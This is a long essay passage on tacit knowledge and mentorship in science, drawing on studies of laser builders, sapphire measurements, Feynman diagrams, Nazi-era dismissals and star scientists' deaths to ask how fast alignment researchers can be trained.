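The people account assumes that researchers know things a newcomer cannot learn by reading. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge to describe such things. *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to tip over steers into the fall, along a curve that depends on the speed and the angle of lean. This rule can be written down, but hardly any cyclists know it, and knowing it would not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi thought that scientific research was full of similar skills, and that novices learned them by working beside a master, often without either of them noticing. He concluded that a craft dies out if nobody practises it for a generation.

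### Copying a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. A gas laser draws its energy from an electric discharge through the gas. Higher pressure gives more power but tends to make the discharge collapse into a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by firing very short electrical pulses across the laser instead of along it, and announced the result in early 1970 after two years of secrecy. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days.

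In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He found them by asking each laboratory to name others. To see whether he had missed any, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked applications for research grants and searched for papers that cited the original work. He found no others. He interviewed people at all seven, usually with a tour of the equipment, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

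The laser suited Collins's purpose because success was obvious. Nearly fifty years later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he recalled that a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. People who leave a seminar convinced they have understood it seldom face such a clear test.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser. In four of the 12 transfers he traced, somebody went to work at another laboratory for a long period, and the others relied on visits and telephone calls. Two attempts to learn from someone who knew all the particulars but had never built the device both failed. Even laboratories that visited a successful builder often failed after the first visit and had to go back. Collins's 1985 book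 *Changing Order* adds that learners were unlikely to succeed without extended contact, and that some never succeeded.

Collins gave Physics Today an example of what the readers were missing. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor to store charge. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they should be, so someone working from one would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench and run a long lead up to the top electrode. That lead had too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current), so the laser would not fire. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

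Other builders went wrong by aiming for more precision than the laser needed. One British laboratory received the equations for the shape of the electrodes, believed they had to be machined very precisely, and couldn't do it. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that a conversation between the two British groups would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

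That conversation never took place, largely because the universities saw one another as competitors. One scientist told Collins that he always told the truth but not the whole truth. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article contains enough to show you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. So part of what Collins found was reticence, which is a different problem from knowledge that nobody can put into words. (In 2021 he remembered the journals as having contained very good information. In 1974 he wrote that the early articles were claims to priority and little else.)

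The successes also don't show that contact with an expert was necessary. Telephoning one is easy, so nearly every successful laboratory would have done it even if it only saved time. The failed attempts to work from paper are better evidence, but there were only a few. Laboratories could also get round the missing knowledge. Collins noted that a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version, so reinvention was possible. One British laboratory whose own attempt had failed bought a laser from a manufacturer.

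### Why knowledge stays untold

Nearly thirty years later, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, examined a measurement that Western physicists had failed to match for much longer. The quality factor of a material, or Q, indicates how slowly its vibrations die away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to match this, but none of them got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

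A physicist measures the Q of a small sapphire cylinder by hanging it in a loop of thread, setting it ringing in a vacuum and timing the decay. Any energy that escapes into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air lowers the reading. In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group then tried 20 ways of hanging a crystal he had left with them, but none worked. He later told them by email that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had seen him work. In June 1999 he returned with another crystal, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

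The visitor used fine silk thread where his Glasgow hosts had used steel piano wire, and he kept it very short. He used a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the pumping time. The Glasgow physicists would have accepted a reading that came out the same several times in a morning, but he kept measuring for days, changing the settings by tiny amounts. He also greased the thread by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and began to record in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread, because some people's skin was too dry.

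Some of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow team mentions that a film of fat, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal. It also has a diagram that shows a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken the diagram as schematic.

Collins identified five reasons why knowledge like this might pass only through personal contact. The examples below are from his study, and the last column is an inference from his definitions.

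| Kind of knowledge | Why it stays untold | Example from the sapphire work | What might replace contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or a journal has no room for it | A poorer vacuum is good enough for trial runs | Fuller reports, and rewards for writing them |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't think to mention it and the learner doesn't know to ask | The thread should be very short | A complete list of settings, checked by an outsider |
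| Ostensive | Words can't convey it, but pointing or showing can | How much grease is enough | Video or physical samples |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | Some details of the thread and clamp | Research into why the method works |
| Uncognised | People can do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | None | Nothing obvious, apart from long practice among people who can do it |

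With concealed knowledge and mismatched salience, somebody could write the knowledge down but hasn't. Collins suggested an easy improvement, that papers report how hard an experiment is. In his invented example, experimenters report that their first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that they now need about seven runs for each new sample. Readers would then know how long to persevere before giving up. The Glasgow leader thought patience was the main thing his group had learned from their visitor.

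He found no uncognised knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups had already absorbed the general habits of physics during their training. The kind of knowledge mentors pass on matters for the people account. If most of it could be written down but hasn't been, a funder can shorten training by paying people to write it down. Training will take about as long as it does now if most of it is like speaking a native language. Christiano said in 2019 that he had not yet managed to communicate his picture of the alignment problem, and either kind of knowledge could have been the obstacle.

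### Feynman diagrams and the case of theory

Alignment theory has no apparatus to set up, unlike work with lasers and sapphire crystals. Collins believed in 1974 that his point held for theory too. He argued that even someone solving a simple equation relies on unstated knowledge, such as whether two appearances of the letter *x* stand for the same thing. But he studied experimenters because their skills were easier to see, and admitted that he did not know how to observe theorists acquiring theirs. Several surveys had suggested that theorists were not aware of getting much information outside formal publications. Collins replied that people often fail to notice where their ideas come from. This may well be true, but it makes his claim about theory very hard to refute.

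The closest evidence comes from a historian of physics. Kaiser (2005), in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, traced how theoretical physicists learned a method of calculation that Richard Feynman introduced in 1948. The method was for quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how electrically charged particles interact. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, and they may exchange any number of them, so a physicist has to add up a series:

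total = (one exchange) + (two exchanges) + (three exchanges) + ...

Each further exchange multiplies a term by about 1/137, so the first few terms should give a good approximation. But even the second round of terms involved hundreds of pieces of algebra, and it was easy to lose some. Feynman drew a small diagram for each way the exchange could happen, with lines for the particles and corners where they meet. Each line and corner corresponds to a factor in an integral. Two electrons can exchange two photons in nine ways, so there are nine diagrams and nine integrals.

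The 28 theorists at Feynman's first presentation of his diagrams could not follow him, though few research skills should be easier to learn from paper. Even Hans Bethe, a leading expert on the subject and Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell, needed repeated coaching. Freeman Dyson, then a young graduate student, made the method usable. He talked with Feynman for months and drove across the country with him, then had long conversations with Julian Schwinger, who had a rival method without diagrams. In 1949 Dyson published step-by-step rules for drawing the diagrams and turning them into equations.

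Kaiser found that physicists rarely learned to use Feynman diagrams from the published rules alone. Dyson had moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in autumn 1948, where he and 11 other junior theorists shared one office because their building wasn't finished. He taught them the method, and they took it to jobs at other universities. From 1949 to 1954, 114 authors used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. The great majority had learned from Dyson or from someone he had trained, and all but two of the others had dealt directly with Feynman. Departments without such a contact did not use the diagrams, even years after the instructions were published. One of Dyson's first converts told a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his thesis topic or leave graduate school, because nobody in town could teach him the method. Soviet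 physicists took up the diagrams about as quickly as physicists elsewhere only after face-to-face workshops with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s.

These figures probably overstate how much contact was necessary. Physicists near the Princeton network had more reason to use the diagrams, because they had collaborators who used them and problems that suited them. A physicist elsewhere might have understood Dyson's papers but had no use for the method. Kaiser counted people who published with the diagrams, so his figures leave out anyone who tried to learn them from a journal and gave up. The letters he found are more direct evidence that the diagrams were difficult. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdoctoral researchers wrote to one another in growing detail to work out why they kept getting different answers to the same calculation.

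The speed of the spread fits the people account less well. The number of competent users grew from two in mid-1948 to 114 published ones by the end of 1954, doubling about once a year. The imaginary alignment field with four-year training cycles grew by only half every four years. Most physicists apparently had to learn the method from a person, but they learned it quickly and could teach it almost at once. It helped that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the institute's director, had accepted his job on condition that he could bring in more young physicists for short stays, usually of two years. A funder could copy that arrangement fairly easily.

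The history partly supports Soares's idea that new frameworks need new people. More than 80 per cent of the authors were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers when they began using the diagrams, and most of the rest were less than seven years past their doctorates. Older physicists did not retrain, but the field did not have to wait for them to retire, because a new cohort was publishing within a few years.

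The young physicists learned a technique, which is much narrower than research taste, but they also picked up some of their teachers' habits. Students at Cornell drew diagrams that looked like one another's and less and less like those drawn at Columbia or Chicago. More than half of the articles with diagrams in the *Physical Review* between 1949 and 1954 were about nuclear physics, where the original justification for the method fails. The method was justified by the small number, 1/137, that multiplies each further term. In nuclear physics that number was somewhere between 7 and 57, so the later terms swamp the earlier ones. Feynman himself warned a colleague in 1951 not to believe any such calculation. Physicists did find other uses for the diagrams, such as keeping track of which particles took part in which reactions, but they had no rule-bound way to calculate nuclear forces with them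 until 1973. If apprentices in alignment theory behave the same way, they may keep applying their mentors' methods to problems those methods don't fit.

### When a chain of practitioners ends

Polanyi worried about lost crafts, and MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) raised a similar possibility for nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Drawing on the historical record and weapons designers' recollections, they argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in a qualified sense become "uninvented". The physics would still be in the textbooks, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of the skill instead of copying it.

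In an article for The Independent, they pointed out that even the atomic bomb's original designers had underestimated how much skill the job took. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

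The United States stopped full nuclear tests in 1992, which could have tested the argument, but its laboratories made sure that experienced designers kept training new ones. Gusterson (2005) described how the remaining designers were trying to train newcomers on simulated explosions and interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s. Even a change of glue in an ageing weapon could alarm them. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It*, the laboratories recruited and trained a new generation with the help of supercomputers and smaller experiments. Senior managers at the laboratories still say that the weapons' reliability ultimately depends on expert judgement. They may be right, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

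An essay on the science blog Nintil discusses how the skill of making Fogbank, a material used in some American nuclear weapons, was lost. When the government wanted more of it after a gap of decades, the new team had the original instructions and could talk to people who had worked on the first batches, but making it again still took years and millions of dollars. The original process had depended on an impurity that nobody on the first team knew about.

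People usually cite Fogbank to show that documents are not enough, but the veterans were not enough either. The knowledge was in the old way of making the material, and it could survive only while somebody kept making it. To protect against that kind of loss, a funder would have to keep a research group working, not just keep its members available for advice.

The same essay has an example that points the other way. In a real experiment, physicists with doctorates but no knowledge of weapons set out to design a nuclear bomb, and apparently succeeded. They did not have to build it, and building seems to require most of the unwritten skill. Their success does not show that a new group could reconstruct alignment theory from the literature, even though producing definitions and proofs is more like designing a bomb than building one. The physicists knew what a successful bomb would do, but alignment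 theorists still disagree about what a solution would look like.

### How long the transfer takes

Collins and Kaiser studied how knowledge moves, and neither measured how many years it takes to train a researcher. The durations in their accounts are short. Glasgow and Moscow physicists needed about three weeks together, spread over a year. Most of the laser builders managed with visits and telephone calls. Dyson trained several colleagues within months. Much of the 20-year delay over sapphire had other causes, including the Cold War and Western doubts that the Russian results were real.

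In each case, though, the learners were already trained physicists who needed one more skill. If a researcher needs a hundred such skills and each takes a few weeks, learning them one at a time would take several years, which may be roughly what happens during a doctorate. None of these studies measured how many skills a researcher needs or how many can be learned at once, so they don't support any particular length of training in alignment. They do suggest that a capable mathematician or physicist could retrain quickly if the rest of what they know carries over.

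We also can't tell from a few cases how much missing skills slow down a whole field. A skill may be essential for one method while researchers have other ways to reach the same goal. Schwinger could calculate without diagrams. An American group measured high Qs in glass by a different technique, and an Australian group briefly reported repeating the Russian sapphire result independently. When a skill is no longer passed on, the delay is therefore the time needed to reinvent it or find a substitute, minus the time it would have taken to learn it from someone. For the TEA laser that delay might have been a few months, and for Fogbank it was years. Better evidence about whole fields would come from cases where a leading scientist or mentor disappears for reasons unrelated to the research.

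### Writing it down

Skills that start as a craft often become routine. Collins described several ways this happens: people learn which details to mention, further research explains why a trick works, or somebody packages the procedure so that users no longer need the skill. The TEA laser was on this path by 1974. Two Canadian firms were manufacturing it, and a new article provided scale drawings, part numbers and a tool for shaping the electrodes. Still, an American laboratory trying to follow the article began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements. Similarly, by the mid-1950s, students of quantum electrodynamics had textbook tables that gave the mathematical expression for each piece of a Feynman diagram.

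This suggests that personal contact matters most while a method is new. Written procedures may spare later researchers an apprenticeship, but the people who write them have usually had one. Dyson could write his rules because he had spent months talking with the two people who understood the rival methods best. A funder who hoped to save money by waiting for good alignment theory textbooks before training people would probably still need to train the people who write them.

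According to the Nintil essay, the process could go much faster. The essay accepts that tacit knowledge is real and that explanation alone can't convey it, but argues that much of what people call tacit is ordinary information that nobody has published. While helping to design a study of ageing in mice, its author noticed that papers on one genetically varied kind of mouse used only females and did not say why. He asked, and learned that the researchers expected the males to be too aggressive, which a paper could have explained in one clause. Conversations like this improved many details of the study but hardly changed its overall design.

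For knowledge that really is hard to state, he proposes large libraries of recordings of experts at work. Learners would watch dozens of hours of an expert doing the task, mistakes included, with commentary where possible. They would try to predict the next step or pick out what matters, and regularly attempt the task themselves. He compares this with learning a language from thousands of examples in context, and mentions one person who reached near-native Japanese in 18 months. He presents the proposal as a hypothesis with indirect support, and concedes that people may have a special aptitude for language.

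Chess is his best example. No grandmaster could explain enough in a hundred hours to make someone else a strong player, yet players can learn from published games, puzzles and computer programs. In one study he cites, hours of serious solitary study predicted players' ratings better than tournament play or coaching did. In rare cases, players have become grandmasters without a coach. But even with centuries of teaching material, mastery takes years, and he found no way to shorten that to months.

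If research is like chess, libraries of examples would make mentor capacity much less of a limit, because thousands of people could learn from the same recordings. The training cycle, the other limit in the people account, would still take years.

Research may also be harder to record than chess. Chess players can see the whole position on the board, and every game has a result. According to the Nintil essay, learning this way requires visible output, since a video of somebody meditating would teach very little. Kaiser begins his history with the physicist George Gamow's joke that he liked being a theorist because he could lie on a couch with his eyes closed and nobody could tell whether he was working. Kaiser thinks the joke has misled people, because most theorists spend their days calculating with tools that others can watch them use. Alignment theorists also leave visible traces, such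 as abandoned definitions, drafts and arguments at a whiteboard. A funder could pay a few of them to record this material and explain why they dropped each idea, then compare newcomers who study it with newcomers who read only the finished papers. If the first group needed much less of a mentor's time to reach the same standard, a good part of what looks like tacit knowledge in alignment theory would be knowledge that nobody had yet recorded.

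## Natural experiments on losing mentors and leading scientists

Leading scientists attract able students and can choose among many applicants, so the fact that their students tend to do well is poor evidence that they are good mentors. If two supervisors teach their students nothing, but one accepts only people who already have a 40 per cent chance of a research career and the other accepts people with a 10 per cent chance, the first will look four times as good. The same problem affects career figures for alumni of alignment training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

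Selection may explain much of the apparent value of a good adviser in economics. In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2024) studied doctoral students at eight highly selective economics departments. Students published more if their advisers were prolific or worked on similar subjects to theirs. They then looked at the total output of each school's students, which does not depend on how students sort themselves among the school's advisers. If prolific advisers really improve their students, a school should produce more successful students when it has more of these advisers. The evidence for this was much weaker. They concluded that successful advisers attract students who are likely to succeed, and do not necessarily improve their chances. The evidence of a real effect was strongest for the adviser's own research output.

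A better test would use cases where students lost their mentors for reasons unrelated to the students. Economists have studied two in particular, the Nazi government's dismissal of university professors and the early deaths of eminent biomedical scientists.

### The dismissals of 1933

In April 1933, about two months after taking power, the Nazis passed a law that they used to expel Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18 per cent. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studied how these losses affected doctoral students.

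The losses were uneven. Of the two leading departments, Göttingen lost ten of its 17 professors and Berlin lost five of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. The dismissed professors were younger than those who stayed, and their work accounted for 47 per cent of the citations that Waldinger counted. Most emigrated at once, so they could not go on supervising informally. Their posts often stayed empty for years, partly because the German states would not pay a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary at the same time.

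At a banquet in 1934, the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert, Göttingen's most famous mathematician, how mathematics was doing there now that it was free of Jewish influence. Hilbert replied that there was really none any more. His department was close to the imaginary case of a theory group that disbands but leaves excellent papers behind. Anyone could still read the published theorems, so if reading were enough to train mathematicians, new students should have done about as well as before.

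Waldinger had records of all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. They typically spent four or five years on courses and about three on a thesis. He measured the quality of a department by how often other researchers cited the articles its professors had published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932. He then compared the change in student outcomes at departments that lost professors with the change over the same years at departments that did not. This removes the effects of lasting differences between departments, such as Göttingen's ability to attract the best students from elsewhere, and of anything that affected all German universities alike.

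The table gives Waldinger's estimates for a rise of one standard deviation in faculty quality (standard deviation measures how widely the departments differed).

| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of one standard deviation more faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the thesis in a top journal | 24 per cent | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19 per cent | +10 percentage points |
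| Had any citations in mathematics journals | 30 per cent | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is a little over half the average, which is large for people who had already chosen to do a doctorate in one of the world's strongest mathematical communities.

Selection could still have had some effect on the results, because good students could avoid Göttingen after 1933 and the average student changed university about once. But people who took their doctorates in 1938 had typically started university in 1930, so most of the students had chosen their first university before the dismissals. The government also persecuted Jewish students, but excluding them did not change Waldinger's results.

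Another worry is that a student who loses a supervisor halfway through a thesis also loses a project, so the loss could do more harm than a good supervisor normally does good. Waldinger's comparison partly addresses this. Students in several departments also saw a professor leave, but average faculty quality there rose because the departing professors' work was less cited than their colleagues'. Even so, a funder wants to know the effect of adding mentors, which may differ from the effect of losing them that Waldinger measured.

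### Teaching, contacts and reputation

Good departments offer more than good teaching, so Waldinger's results do not show which of their advantages helped students. He estimated the effect of the number of students per professor separately, because students might have done worse only because fewer professors remained to supervise them. He told Times Higher Education that his results ruled out crowding as the explanation, and that the best way to foster excellent research was to set up large doctoral programmes at a few very good universities. Similarly, Angrist and Diederichs found that the total research output of economics students rose in proportion to their numbers, with no sign that bigger classes did harm.

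This suggests that larger classes don't necessarily weaken the teaching, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes mentors can take on more students. However, the evidence covers only the class sizes that universities tried.

Well-known professors also know people who hire. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research* describes a study of doctoral advisers in economics that isolates this advantage. The study scored advisers by their position in the network of co-authors, with more credit for links to well-connected people. It then compared students of the same adviser in different years, using changes in how well connected the adviser's co-authors were. Students got better jobs when their adviser was better connected. Because the comparison is between students of the same adviser, the adviser's lasting qualities, including any talent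 for teaching, cannot explain this.

Part of the effect Waldinger found on professorships may come from introductions and recommendation letters. A funder can supply contacts much faster than skill, for instance by paying for conferences or visits. If contacts explain most of the benefit, a newcomer may need far less of a mentor's time than the people account suggests. Contacts explain the effect on theses less convincingly, though a famous supervisor's name may have helped with journal editors too.

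There is also a problem with treating a professorship as a measure of ability. Germany had a limited number of chairs, so when a Göttingen student won one, somebody else went without. Better mentors might have changed who got the posts without adding to the number of people capable of filling them. This makes a large difference in the growth model. Suppose better mentoring raised the share of trainees who become mentors by about half, as in Waldinger's figures, from 15 to 23 per cent. The number of mentors would then grow each cycle by a factor of

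1 + 4 × 0.23 − 0.1 = 1.82,

and a field with 50 mentors would reach 500 in about 15 years instead of 23. But if the number of posts were the limit, better mentoring alone would not shorten the wait at all.

Citations have a different weakness as a measure of mentor quality in alignment, which is that they may show only which approaches are popular. Mathematicians in the 1930s largely agreed on what counted as a proof and which journals were good, so a highly cited professor was probably good at mathematics, and a student could learn to meet the same standard. Alignment theorists agree less about what progress would look like. This could make mentors more valuable, because students can't learn the standards from a textbook, but also more dangerous, because a student may spend years acquiring a confident mentor's mistaken view of the problem. We can't tell from Waldinger's data which effect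 would be bigger.

We also can't learn from them how long training has to take. Students from the ten best departments took 7.2 years on average from starting university to finishing a doctorate, compared with 7.7 years elsewhere. This is a raw comparison, so the difference may reflect which students went to the best departments. Waldinger estimated effects on four outcomes, but length of training was not one of them. He found that students with better professors achieved more in roughly the same time, which, if anything, suggests that a student with an excellent mentor might reach a given standard sooner.

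The professorships and lifetime citations took decades to accumulate. Only the effect on theses appeared within a few years, so it is the most relevant to a funder who expects to have little time.

### Losing colleagues and losing buildings

The professors who kept their jobs in 1933 also lost colleagues. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger examined whether this damaged their own research. He found that their productivity depended heavily on the quality of their co-authors but not on the quality of the people in their department. He concluded that local colleagues matter much more to young researchers, who do not yet have a professional network outside their university.

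This evidence partly supports the people account, since students do seem to depend on those around them. But researchers eventually stop depending on a good department and can work almost anywhere, provided they have good coauthors. A funder offering office space alongside senior alignment researchers should therefore give priority to trainees. Experienced researchers may gain more from money for joint projects with people elsewhere.

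Research on sudden deaths among biomedical scientists also found that losing an eminent co-author reduced output. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed 5,267 co-authors of 112 eminent scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57. It matched nearly all of these co-authors with a similar scientist whose eminent co-author had not died. After a death, the surviving co-authors' output, with more weight given to papers in more cited journals, fell by 5 to 8 per cent relative to the comparison group and never recovered. The fall took three or four years to become statistically clear, perhaps because the survivors were still using the dead scientist's last ideas or their existing grants had not yet run out.

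Azoulay and colleagues inferred that the surviving co-authors had lost a source of ideas they could not replace. The damage was greatest among those who worked on topics similar to the star's, and among co-authors of the most cited stars. If each team had instead lost somebody with a particular skill, close and recent collaborators should have suffered much more than people who had written one paper with the star years before, but the difference was small and could have been chance. Losing a star with ties to grant panels was no worse than losing one without, which suggests that lost influence over funding was not the cause either.

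About 8 per cent of the co-authors had trained under the star. Their output fell slightly less than that of the other co-authors, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is consistent with training giving people abilities that they keep when the mentor is gone. The evidence is weak, because these former trainees had all gone on to academic posts and the study excluded anyone who had only recently finished training. It was designed to measure scientists' influence on other established scientists, so it probably misses most of what a mentor does for a novice.

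Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how German science departments were affected by losing staff in the dismissals and by bomb damage to their buildings in the Second World War. In the short run, losing 10 per cent of a department's human capital reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05. Only the effect of the dismissals persisted in the long run.

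Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, think the quick recovery from bombing makes sense for ordinary laboratory space and basic equipment, because universities can easily replace them. For an alignment funder, the closest equivalents are probably offices and rented computing power. The funder can buy both later, so Waldinger's comparison supports spending on people first.

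Waldinger's study gives weaker support to the idea that lost people cannot be replaced in time. It measured the output of German departments, but most of the dismissed mathematicians continued their careers abroad, most often in the United States, so science as a whole lost much less than Germany did. Similarly, an alignment researcher who leaves an institute is a loss to the field only if they give up alignment for another subject.

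Germany was also not a fair test of how quickly money can rebuild a department. Its universities were recruiting under a dictatorship, then during a war, and then in a defeated country. The law that created the vacancies had also driven out many of the people best qualified to fill them. A wealthy funder that could hire from anywhere in the world might have repaired the damage much sooner. A weakened department may also keep attracting weaker recruits for decades, even if each takes only a few years to train, so a long-lasting loss does not necessarily mean that training is slow.

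### Testing Planck's remark

Leading scientists can also hold a field back. Soares quotes Planck's remark that new truths triumph when their opponents die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this claim by studying 452 eminent biomedical scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Half of them were 61 or younger.

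To find out what happened to a star's field, the economists first had to define the field. They took the papers that each star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and for each paper they collected the related articles suggested by PubMed, the American database of biomedical research. PubMed matches papers by subject, regardless of who cited or worked with whom. This gave them 3,076 small subfields that had lost a star, which they compared with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around similar papers by stars who were still alive.

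After a star's death, the number of papers by the star's former co-authors fell by about 21 per cent and the number by everyone else rose by about 9 per cent, both relative to the comparison subfields. Former co-authors had written only a small share of the papers, so within five years the rise had fully made up for the fall. The extra papers were also unusually influential. Among papers by people who had never written with the star, the number in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom three quarters hardly changed.

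Planck was partly right, since new people did bring new ideas into a field once its leading figure had gone. Most of them had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and many were already experienced in other areas, so they were not mainly a younger generation that had grown up with a new truth. The leading figure's established rivals within the subfield did not take over. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, drew on more recent research and mostly did not build on its existing papers.

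Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that the new papers broke radically with the subfield's earlier beliefs. They checked whether later scientists who cited the new papers stopped citing the older work behind them, which would be a sign of such a break. Azoulay thinks the changes were probably what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, in which a consensus shifts gradually, according to Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019). Soares was thinking of much rarer events, such as the arrival of quantum physics. Earlier researchers had tested whether older scientists are slower than younger ones to accept ideas of that kind, and found little support for it. So Soares's claim that revolutions need new generations still rests mainly on his interpretation of a few histories.

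Few of the stars could have blocked outsiders directly, since only three of the 452 had sat on a government grant panel in their last five years and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders did not want to challenge a famous scientist. The evidence for this is that papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 13 per cent after the death of a more cited star, but by only about 4 per cent after that of a less cited one.

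A star's collaborators could apparently keep outsiders away even after the star died. Among the more cited stars, the rise was 22 per cent in subfields with papers on a wider range of topics, and 7 per cent in those focused on a narrow set of ideas. There was no rise where an unusually large number of the star's collaborators had served on grant panels. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because the subfields may also differ in other ways and some of the gaps could be due to chance.

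This is a warning for a funder who wants to build a mentorship chain. The most obvious way is to pay the few best alignment theorists to take students, then ask them and their former students to judge the next round of applications. That would probably produce capable researchers, but it could also produce a close-knit group that discourages outsiders with better ideas. A cheap precaution would be to reserve some grants for people with no connection to the group and have independent reviewers assess their applications.

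The warning may be less urgent for a young field. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping can help when a field is starting out, because shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's work. Alignment theory seemed to have the opposite problem in 2023, when Soares complained that its research leaders did not "stack", or combine their efforts on a shared programme. Famous figures were apparently not deterring newcomers from starting their own programmes. Azoulay and colleagues also caution against applying their findings to fields with very different working habits. They expect fields where people work alone or in tiny groups, as many alignment theorists do, to change direction more easily.

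The newcomers to these subfields had never written a paper with the star, yet some of them produced the subfield's most cited work soon after they arrived. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the people account. It fits better with how quickly Feynman diagrams spread among physicists who were already trained.

The newcomers' total output did not increase, so the time they spent on a dead star scientist's subject came partly out of their earlier work. A similar shift might still be worthwhile for alignment, since the field is small and a modest number of mathematicians or computer scientists would enlarge it considerably. But biologists who change subfield can still rely on familiar methods, and reviewers will broadly agree on whether their results are sound. Alignment theory lacks that agreement, even though mathematicians who move into it bring their technique with them.

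## Interviews, surveys and programme records on training empirical safety researchers

The mathematicians, physicists and biologists in these studies had trained for years at universities. Many newcomers to alignment research train instead through a fellowship, spending a few months on one project under an experienced researcher. Most of the projects are experiments on existing AI models. The organisers of these fellowships have published a good deal about how people enter the field, but they depend on donors who believe the field needs more people.

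### How a fellowship works

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, grew out of a pilot for about five people and is now the largest of these programmes. Applicants choose broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy, and then apply to particular mentors. The general application form takes an hour or two and is followed by reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews that vary with the mentor. Neel Nanda, who supervises interpretability research, sets applicants a ten-hour research task.

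Ryan Kidd took part in the pilot and now co-directs MATS. In Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), a podcast interview, he said that he liked tests such as Nanda's best because they come closest to the actual job. He put the latest acceptance rate at 4 or 5 per cent of the people who began an application, and about 7 per cent of those who completed one. (MATS sponsors the podcast, and its host has donated to MATS.)

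The main programme lasts ten to 12 weeks. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Most fellows also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles. Fellows hand in a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. Those who show promise can apply for another six to 12 months of funding and mentoring, and about 80 per cent of recent applicants for this extension succeeded. MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, as well as housing, meals and travel.

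This takes very little of a mentor's time. A fellow who gets only the promised hour a week spends 10 to 12 hours with a mentor over the main programme. If the weekly meetings continue through a year's extension, the total is a little over 60. Some mentors give more. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group that takes MATS fellows, two or three hours a week is not uncommon.

When training takes so little of a mentor's time, it can soon add more research than it displaces. Suppose a mentor spends four hours of a 40-hour week on four fellows for a year, and each fellow then produces 0.3 times as much as the mentor. By the earlier break-even formula, training them is worthwhile if the horizon is longer than about 13 months. This counts only the fellows' own research, and someone who can do useful research after a year may still be far from able to train others.

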